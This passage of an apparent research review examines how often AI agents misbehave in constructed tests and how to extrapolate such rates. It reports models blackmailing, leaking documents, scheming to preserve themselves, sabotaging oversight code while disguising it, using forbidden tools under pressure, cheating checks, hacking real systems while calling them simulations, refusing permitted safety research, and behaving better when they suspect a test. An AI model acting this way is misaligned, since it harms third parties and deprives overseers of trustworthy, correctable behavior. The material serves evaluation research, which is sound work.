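Gemini 3.1 Pro's misbehavior rate was 34.9% in the ablation that removed opportunity. An ablation removes one ingredient at a time, and this one removed the information that pointed to an opening but left the agent its tools, so misbehavior was still possible. In an office scenario, for example, the agent no longer learns that a certain administrator could extend its trial period, but it can still email anyone in the company. The ablation therefore tests a narrower change than taking away the agent's access.

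Neither pressure nor opportunity was necessary for these models to misbehave, although the fraud triangle presents both as necessary conditions. The triangle is therefore more useful as a list of things to vary than as a law of behavior. Combining threat and opportunity also affects models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior rate with both is more than double the sum of its separate rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is below the sum. A developer who has measured the effects of threat and opportunity separately still has to test them together.

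If agents often misbehave when they have an opportunity but face no threat, these cases could account for most of the estimated misbehavior. For example, if 1,000 runs offered an opportunity and 100 of them also contained a threat, we would expect about 36 misbehaviors in the 100 runs with a threat and 281 in the other 900, at Grok 4.20's rates. Nearly nine tenths of the misbehavior would occur in runs that the strict exposure rate leaves out.

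A model can have a low misbehavior rate because it fails to notice the opportunity to misbehave. GPT-5.4 mini's written reasoning showed awareness of the opportunity in fewer than half of its responses. Among the clearly judged responses that did show awareness, the model misbehaved in 24%, compared with 14.3% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed awareness in nearly every response but rarely misbehaved. Zhang and colleagues warn that models that behave well because they miss what is at stake may stop behaving well as they become more capable. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of awareness, because a model can leave out what influenced it.

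### Stronger pressure and harmless names

*PropensityBench* varies the degree of pressure on the agent, whereas most of these experiments vary only whether a threat is present. In each of its 979 scenarios, the agent has two tools for completing its task. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent cannot fix, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden one.

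If the agent holds out, it receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure, with later ones coming from more senior people. The messages use one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of greater power, or hints that nobody is checking. In the deadline series, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Combining the scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

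The table shows how often five of the 12 models used the forbidden tool. The last column shows how often they used it when the researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
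| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

A test without pressure would have missed a large difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Their misbehavior rates are similar without pressure, but under pressure Gemini's is more than six times as high.

The rise in the average from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure. The score counts any use of the forbidden tool up to the highest level, and the agent gets up to 12 turns at each level, so a full run can last 156 turns. Some agents might have used the tool without any pressure because the safe tool kept failing. A control with 156 turns and no pressure messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of repeated failure.

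When models used the forbidden tool, they did so at pressure level 2.5 of 12 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to its maximum rate by level 4, while GPT-4o's rate rose steadily over the whole range. Mild pressure is surely more common at work than the threat of a company's collapse. An estimate of exposure that counted only real runs under severe pressure would therefore miss most of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro is at risk of using a forbidden tool.

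The effect of the tool names is harder to dismiss, because the researchers changed nothing else. For example, they renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" but kept the tool's function and explicit warning the same. Such renaming almost quadrupled o4-mini's misbehavior rate. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the results.

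Real software tends to have bland names, so the last column may be closer to ordinary use than the middle one. But few companies install a tool and leave it enabled while forbidding the agent to use it.

### Instructions and the chance of an audit

Deployers can also change an agent's misbehavior rate through its instructions. When Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaks fell from 96% to 75%. In *From 8B to Frontier*, safety instructions cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9% but left DeepSeek Chat's practically unchanged, at 72% without them and 74% with them. Instructions can also raise the rate. Ministral 8B, a small model, went from 18% to 68% when it was told that all strategies were acceptable.

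*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, added a sentence to the blackmail scenario's prompt that gave the probability of an audit of the agent's actions as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. The paper tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The rate of harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. The models also referred to the probability more in their written reasoning as it increased.

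Telling the models who would suffer did not consistently change their misbehavior rates. In some runs the prompt included a statement that the engineering team would lose their jobs, and in others that the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences.

In another version, the researchers told the models outright that the scenario was a behavioral test. Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior rate fell to about the level it had reached with a high audit probability, DeepSeek-R1's fell partway to its own high-audit level, and Claude Opus 4's barely moved. The mention of an audit may therefore have lowered Sonnet 4's rate mainly by signaling that somebody was watching, rather than by making the model weigh the risk of getting caught. *From 8B to Frontier* raises another possibility, that a model treats a notice about monitoring as an implicit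 instruction to behave.

Monitoring notices do not work on every model or for every harm. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when the prompt said that a compliance team would review its actions, 24 points lower than when the prompt said that nobody would. For DeepSeek V3.2, the gap was only 4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in 65% of runs with the monitoring notice, 87% when the prompt said there would be no review, and 54% when the prompt did not mention review, so adding the notice did not reduce leaks compared with leaving it out.

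These results complicate the formula for expected harm, because an audit can affect both the factor for misbehavior and the factor for the safeguards that stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 60% of exposed runs without audits and in 30% when its prompt announces them, and that the audits stop half of the misbehavior that still occurs. Harm then occurs in 15% of exposed runs. A developer who combined the 60% from a test without audits with the audits' 50% success rate would estimate 30%, twice the actual rate. To avoid this error, the test has to use the same prompt and the same announced safeguards as the product.

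### New releases

A misbehavior rate applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 misbehaved a third as often as GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved. The fall is even steeper in the original blackmail scenario, for which *From 8B to Frontier* reports rates of 91% for GPT-4.1, 1% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 0%, even when the prompt said that no human would review its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% too, but it identified the scenario as a test, so this result may be a poor guide to its behavior in situations that it doesn't recognize as tests.

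Newer models are not always safer. The blackmail rate rose across four DeepSeek models, from 72% to 94%, 95% and 99%. Safety instructions reduced the rate from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 99% to 64% for V4 Pro. A company that tested Flash with these instructions and later switched to Pro without retesting would underestimate the blackmail rate by a factor of more than six.

Misbehavior rates also vary with model size. In the AM-Bench results, the rate rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4 nano. Companies often choose small models for routine work because they are cheap, so a rate for the largest model in a family may not describe the model that handles most of the tasks.

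The meaning of a lower misbehavior rate depends on how the developer achieved it. Anthropic attributes the behavior of its Claude 4 models largely to the fact that the great majority of their alignment training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. In later experiments, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. The average rate on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

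However, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's broader automated audits. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, lowered the test rate just as much and also improved the audit results. Two versions of the same model can therefore have the same score on a blackmail test but quite different rates of misbehavior in other situations. Applying the test rate to those situations would underestimate the harm from the version trained on the larger set.

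### Why there is no single rate

Each of these experiments measures r(m, c), the misbehavior rate of model m under conditions c, for a few combinations of m and c. The conditions include the goal, the threat, the opportunity, the available alternatives, the instructions, the tools, and even small details such as the AI's name. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

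The overall rate for a model in a given deployment is a weighted average:

R(m) = Σ w(c) × r(m, c)

where w(c) is the share of the exposed runs that have conditions c, and the weights add up to 1. A benchmark average uses the same formula with weights that the researchers chose. In AM-Bench, every scenario has a weight of 1/35. Zhang and colleagues selected the seven industries from data on where people actually use AI, so the choice of settings has some basis in practice. But each industry gets five scenarios however much work agents do in it, and each threat counts equally however often it occurs.

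The weights matter because rates in single scenarios ranged from 0 to 100%. A model that always misbehaves in one of the 35 scenarios and never in the others would have a benchmark average of 2.9%. Its rate would be 50% in a company where half of the exposed runs resemble that scenario, and zero in a company where none do.

The 8,750 responses in the main test measure the models' behavior quite well in 35 situations, but more responses per scenario would not show how the models would behave in other situations. The scenarios cover 35 of 245 possible combinations of industry, threat and opportunity. Zhang and colleagues left out the rest partly because some would be unrealistic, and they caution against generalizing to whole industries.

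Other tests are even further from a representative sample. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but it means choosing scenarios for their vividness, regardless of how common they are.

The search for scenarios can also distort comparisons between models. Lynch and colleagues developed a scenario about sabotage in an AI laboratory mainly by trying versions of it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11, another model did so in one, and the remaining ten models never did. They warn against ranking models on such figures. A different version of the scenario might have led another model to interfere, and 20 runs are too few for precise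 rates. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34% to 74%.

Repeating the same scenario can produce a different blackmail rate. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs in the 2025 study and in 91% in the LessWrong rerun, which used a different model as the judge. An error of that size would hardly matter for expected harm. The difference between a situation with a 91% rate and one with a 1% rate would matter a great deal, as would not knowing which an agent meets more often.

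## Whether rates from constructed tests carry over to real use

A rate from a constructed scenario helps predict harm only if the model would behave the same way under similar pressures in real work. Critics of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study doubted that it would, and later experiments have tested parts of their objection.

### The dispute over contrived prompts

The critics complained that the prompts pushed the model towards its goal and that the scenarios left it almost no options except harm. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the early exchanges. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work" and suspected that the model misbehaved only because the scenario was strange or gave it good reason to worry about its replacement. Another critic, 1a3orn, mocked the researchers for presenting the model's scheming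 as its own idea when their instructions had vaguely suggested it. Wyatt Walls pointed to a test in which the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. The line mentioned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals.

Walls also gave the main reply, which is that if one line can change a model's behavior that much, real deployments are at risk too, because many real prompts will be carelessly written. A manager who tells an agent to hit its target whatever happens pushes the model in the same direction as the test prompt did, even without having blackmail in mind. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, answered that the behavior persisted without the disputed line.

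nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenarios to bring them closer to real use and to remove legitimate reasons for concern about the replacement. Claude Opus 4 still very often schemed to preserve itself, and nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results. In these versions the line about goals did seem to matter, which conflicts with Lynch's answer. nostalgebraist wrote the scenarios quickly and didn't claim that they were especially good, but they make it hard to blame the result entirely on the oddities of the original.

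Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the study on different grounds. He said Anthropic does not want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario, so blackmail in such a scenario is still a failure. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it does not make the 96% rate a forecast of how often blackmail would occur in real use.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming more broadly. It compares this research to attempts to teach apes language, which it says failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigor and unclear standards of evidence. It recommends relying less on anecdotes and including proper control conditions. The 2025 study did have controls, so the criticism applies more to striking single transcripts than to the study's main results.

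### Changing single factors in more realistic settings

*AutoHoney* moves the scenario into real software with an automated pipeline that plants honeypots, realistic opportunities to pursue a harmful goal, in production codebases. The researchers gave ordinary models a conflicting goal through the system prompt, through planted documentation, or through cues in the code. They varied the conditions across four codebases and recorded how often the models schemed, for example by sabotaging an oversight mechanism and disguising the change as code cleanup.

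The presence of a goal, the intensity of the threat and the scope of the task strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. Tight deadlines help make the blackmail scenario look artificial, but since urgency had little effect, their absence from a real run may offer little protection. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. In the 2025 study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4's leak rate depended heavily on what the goal was.

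The tests used real codebases with invented goals, such as promoting pencils. Few companies' documentation urges a coding agent to do that, so the results still depend on conditions that the researchers added.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working as a research assistant inside Anthropic. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the agent worked alone or with a user, and whether the research would change the agent's own model or a different one. Every task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research by doing it badly.

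The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of them and rejected every flag. The two newer Claude models often refused to help, mainly because they objected to the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's autonomy. A refusal can be a nuisance, but the user can see it, so it would add nothing to an estimate of harm from sabotage.

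Much of the apparent disagreement between these results and the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues may come from the choice of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered secretly in that scenario. The two tests roughly share only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and it never interfered secretly in that scenario either, although in 8 of 20 runs it blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

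The method of counting also affects the rate. In both tests, another model played the users and wrote the results of the agent's actions. In the UK test, it could also rewind the conversation and try again if the agent refused or suspected a test. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the last branch of the conversation, for any branch, and for the average over branches. Real users rarely get to rewind an agent. If a model had a 10% chance of misbehaving on each of three independent branches, the any-branch rate would be 27%.

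Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of security incidents includes a rare experiment that started from a real run. During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the website of a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript and changed one piece of evidence at a time. The table shows how often the model then accessed the company's system, including when it only read pages or data.

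| Change to the evidence | Reruns with access |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Domain record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Banner on the system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its behavior depended on whether it saw any indication that it should keep out. A survey of real runs would therefore need to record how clearly each agent knew what it was allowed to touch, as well as whether it faced a conflict, a threat and an opportunity.

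### When the agent has to discover the conflict

Anthropic raised a more specific doubt about its own 2025 prompts, which put many important facts right next to each other. This may have led to a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model that reads about an affair assumes it is supposed to use that information, just as a theater audience expects a pistol on the wall to be fired. In a real mailbox, the agent would have to find the relevant messages among many others and work out how they fit together.

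In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measured how much a test's format matters. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts in which a model can keep its goal only by doing the harm. They presented the same conflicts in several formats, from a bare choice between two answers to a simulated mailbox. All their results come from one 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

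In the bare format, they read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer. The log-odds of the harmful answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of refusal) roughly followed a simple sum:

log-odds of harm ≈ a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

Here a, b and c are constants. Jaipersaud and Creager estimated importance and severity separately, by asking the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. The sum explained 56% of the variation among conflicts they had not used to fit it. The goals from two well-known safety tests, including the 2025 study, were near the middle of the importance scale, so at least by this model's ranking, those tests did not rely on unusually important goals.

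They next asked the model to act on its answer with one of two tools. After a harmful answer it took the harmful action about 98% of the time, and after a refusal about 3% of the time, which gives

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × P(harmful answer)

The model's choice therefore predicted its action almost perfectly, but only in a setting where it already faced the decision and had nothing else to do.

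Placing the conflicts in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. If the model was evenly split on a conflict in the bare format, the fitted line puts the odds of the harmful answer at about 1 to 1,900 with the story added. The ranking of conflicts by risk changed much less. A bare questionnaire could therefore help testers choose which situations to study, but it would be a poor way to estimate rates.

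For open-ended responses, Jaipersaud and Creager split the harmful-action rate into two factors:

harmful-action rate = P(resolution) × P(harm | resolution)

A response resolves the conflict if the model takes the harmful action or refuses and accepts the loss of its goal. Anything else, such as alerting a human or taking a safe alternative, counts as no resolution. When the model described its next action in a sentence, it resolved the conflict in 91.7% of responses, and 52.1% of those resolutions were harmful. The harmful-action rate was therefore 47.8% (0.917 × 0.521).

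When the model had to give its action as a tool call, it resolved slightly fewer conflicts but chose harm much more often when it resolved one, so the calculation became 0.869 × 0.849 = 0.738. For this model, a test in which it only states what it would do next would underestimate how often it does harm when it has tools.

The mailbox experiments used 94 of the conflicts, with 1,880 runs in each of three versions. The goal, the messages and the tools stayed the same, but the model had to discover more in each successive version.

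| What the model had to discover | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the messages were open and the prompt named the harmful action as the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action would keep the goal: the messages were open | 25.4% |
| The messages, and then which action would keep the goal | 2.8% |

In the last version, 84% of runs ended without a resolution. The model caused harm in 2.8% of all runs, but in roughly 17.5% of the runs that reached a resolution (2.8% divided by about 16%). Of the 1,880 runs, about 50 ended in harm, 250 in a refusal and 1,580 in neither. Someone who saw only the 2.8% might conclude that the model had refused nearly every time.

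A low rate of this kind could rise as agents get better at finding information. The second version of the mailbox gives a rough idea of how much, because it is the same task with the search already done. If this model got better at searching but was no more likely to do harm with what it found, its rate would rise from 2.8% to about 25%.

That forecast may be too pessimistic. The 84% includes both runs in which the model never found the facts and runs in which it may have found them and acted sensibly. A better agent might act sensibly more often. An automated judge sorted the runs, and a researcher who checked 30 of them agreed with its classification of 25. Newer models can also make very different choices once they see an opportunity, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in AM-Bench.

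Publishing both how often a model resolves the conflict and how often it then chooses harm would therefore help. A model that resolves 16% of conflicts and chooses harm in 17.5% of those has the same overall rate of harmful choices as one that resolves every conflict and chooses harm in 2.8%. Better search could make the first model much more dangerous but would not affect the second.

The misbehavior rate also has to match how exposure is counted. A company might count every run in which the relevant messages were in the mailbox, or only runs in which the agent opened them. For this model, the first count would go with the 2.8% rate and the second with the 25.4% rate. Multiplying the first count by the higher rate would overestimate the harm by a factor of about nine.

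### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, could make a measured rate too low or too high. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its honesty is being tested, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and therefore expects no real harm.

Anthropic used the 2025 blackmail scenario to test whether Claude Opus 4 acted differently when it called the situation real than when it called it an evaluation. Anthropic added a notice to the prompt that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and told it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, the model called the situation an evaluation 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and did not decide in the remaining 13.8%. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

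These figures show a correlation between what the model said and what it did in each run. Anthropic did not assign the belief at random, so something else may have influenced both. For example, in runs where the model reasoned more carefully, it might have been more likely both to notice the artificial details and to reject blackmail. A model already inclined against blackmail might also have been more likely to call the situation a test. The model's statements are also imperfect evidence of what it believed.

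Any correction depends on whether the model's belief caused the difference in blackmail rates. Among the runs in which the model gave an answer, the overall rate was about 19%. If its belief caused the difference, a test that always convinced the model that the scenario was real would give a rate of about 55%, nearly three times as high. If some other feature of the runs caused it, a more convincing test might still give about 19%.

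Other evidence on this point is mixed. The notice clearly lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate. Even if the model had blackmailed in every undecided run, its rate would have been only 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without the notice. This suggests that thinking about tests reduces blackmail, although the notice may also have implied that somebody was watching. But in the workshop experiment on audit probabilities, Claude Opus 4's rate barely changed when the prompt included an explicit statement that the scenario was a behavioral test.

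Changing a model's internal activity is a more direct test than reading its statements. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Anthropic of a model that had scored close to zero on misalignment tests but often recognized them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity tied to this recognition, the model misbehaved more, which suggests the measured rate was too low. The paper's own thesis, as its title indicates, is that models misbehave to please researchers. That would suggest measured rates are too high, since such a model would have less reason to misbehave in real use.

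The security exercises of 2026 provide stronger evidence that models can act harmfully while suspecting that a situation is fake. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents by giving models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by exceeding its stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way.

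In the simulation, that belief was correct, so these rates may be too high for situations a model would recognize as real. Anthropic also thinks a fixed environment would produce lower rates, because the auditing model that ran the exercise actively tried to provoke harm.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation may sometimes be an excuse. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a model finds reasons to call its surroundings fake whenever that helps it finish a task, it may do the same in real work.

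Evaluation awareness can also occur during real attacks. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, notes that OpenAI's agents recognized a well-known public evaluation during the original attack. In the reproduction, GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its capabilities, which led it to try creative hacks outside the task's limits. The study suggests that awareness may have affected its results but does not treat it as the main explanation.

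A single model's runs do not always show clearly whether evaluation awareness raises or lowers misbehavior. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by multiplying every test rate by the same number.

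### Tests built from real prompts and code

A partial remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. Testers often have another model write the results of an agent's tool calls. *SchemeArena* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o for this because live tools may change or become unavailable. This keeps the test stable, but invented results can reveal that the agent is being tested.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the model that builds the tests a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use of Claude Code, and asked it to identify the test. The judge chose wrong in 4.6% of pairs without the library and 32.8% with it. If it could not tell the two apart, it would choose wrong in 50%.

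In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to fix software so that it passed an impossible check, without altering the check. Its rate of cheating did not change significantly as the tests became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results on this behavior, but the judge could still usually tell that the tests were tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models may change their behavior only when they are almost certain whether they are in a test.

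Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation itself revealed that it was a test. With real materials alone, the judge was almost never fooled. A more detailed version of the scenario fooled it in 15.0% of cases, and adding the real materials to that version raised the share to only 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues found the same limit. They ran ordinary tasks, taken from the UK institute's own use of Claude Code, through their simulation. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated transcripts from the real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests. When it reasoned first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test in 36.3% of those scenarios, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

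Souly and colleagues argue that a test result isn't necessarily invalid because an unusual task made the agent suspicious. If a real user gave the agent the same task, it would probably be suspicious then too, so the test would still show how it behaves in such cases. Suspicion caused by fake-looking files or tool results is a bigger problem, because real runs don't contain them. Using real codebases in tests can reduce this suspicion.

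When Kissane and colleagues gave their judge pairs of transcripts that both came from real use, it tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests, which gives this argument some support. A model may therefore be most suspicious in the real situations where its behavior matters most, so a test that removed all suspicion could also misrepresent those situations.

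## Predicting rare failures from small samples

Even the most realistic test has far fewer runs than a product in use. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but an agent with 10 million runs a year would produce about 100 such failures. Some researchers try to estimate the rate of these rare failures by extrapolating from near misses. Others make failures artificially common in tests and then adjust the measured rate to correct for this.

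### What zero failures prove

Suppose a model fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained agents, uses this formula for tests without failures. For 1,000 runs, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%, so 10 million runs of the same kind could still include 30,000 failures. A simple approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

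The 0.3% bound applies only to runs of the same kind as those tested. If all 1,000 runs repeat a blackmail scenario, it is a bound on the conditional misbehavior rate and applies only to exposed runs. In the earlier invented example, 10 of 10 million runs met all three conditions, so the bound would imply an average of at most 0.03 misbehaviors a year. If the 1,000 runs are ordinary office work, the chance that even one meets the conditions is only 0.1% at that exposure rate, so we would learn almost nothing about how the model acts under pressure.

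A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that if a model fails in 1% of runs, 299 runs are enough to bring the chance of finding no failures below 5%. But if it fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, will find no failures 95% of the time, and a test of 10,000 prompts will find none 37% of the time.

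Real test runs are rarely independent, because many share a scenario or a template. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. AM-Bench has 875 responses per model, 25 for each scenario. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, these carry about as much information as 257 independent responses, so a result with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2% instead of 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself for formal reporting.

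Developers don't always publish enough to calculate a bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without the number of runs does not establish that there were no failures. Four failures in 1,000 runs would also round to 0%. The same paper found that some published figures count tasks that a model may attempt up to 30 times, so neither the number of tasks nor the number of attempts is the number of independent runs.

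Testers learn more from each trial if they know their method reliably finds the failure when it exists. In an example from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. To establish the 90% figure, testers have to run the campaign on a model they know has the behavior. Almost no laboratory reports the results of this check.

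Testers also don't have to fix the number of runs in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes continuing to test until an upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen failure drops below a chosen threshold. Without further assumptions, testers can only get a useful bound from the test results, because a model could have a huge number of different failures, each too rare to have appeared yet. This method, too, assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

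### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that behaves well in a test may have come close to misbehaving. One way to measure how close is the elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to a fixed input shows the unwanted behavior. Two inputs may both get harmless responses in a test even though their elicitation probabilities are 1% and one in a billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Anthropic's summary for general readers, which has the same title, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

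Suppose a deployment will have n inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. The behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model responds once to each input:

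aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

All three depend heavily on the riskiest inputs, and the riskiest of a million inputs will probably not be among the thousand in a test. To extrapolate to it, the method first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, which would all sit close to zero on a linear scale.

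Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible forms for the distribution of the highest values in large samples. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer inputs reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. One input in n scores above the value of ψ at which S = 1/n. Because log(1/n) = −log n,

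−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

In the paper, the last line has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it. Converting the score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) gives the forecast of the worst-query risk among n inputs.

Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 inputs. The highest is 1.1%, a score of −1.5, and the tenth highest is 0.06%, a score of −2.0. About one input in 1,000 therefore reaches −1.5, and about one in 100 reaches −2.0. If the other eight scores lie on the line between these two points, a = −4.605 and b = −13.816. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs then adds 0.5 to the forecast score.

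| Number of inputs | Score of the riskiest | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The same line gives the behavior frequency. An elicitation probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and about one input in 5.4 million would exceed that score.

If the line also describes the less risky inputs, the model fails on average in about 6 of every 100,000 responses. A test with one response to each of 1,000 inputs would find no failures 94% of the time, while a deployment with 100,000 inputs would have about six failures. The aggregate risk of that deployment is over 99%, even though the model fails on the riskiest input only about one time in five. Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk can be high when no single input has a high elicitation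 probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments tested misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues measured how likely two Claude models and their two base models were to give one specific harmful answer. They chose a specific answer because they could calculate its probability without sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

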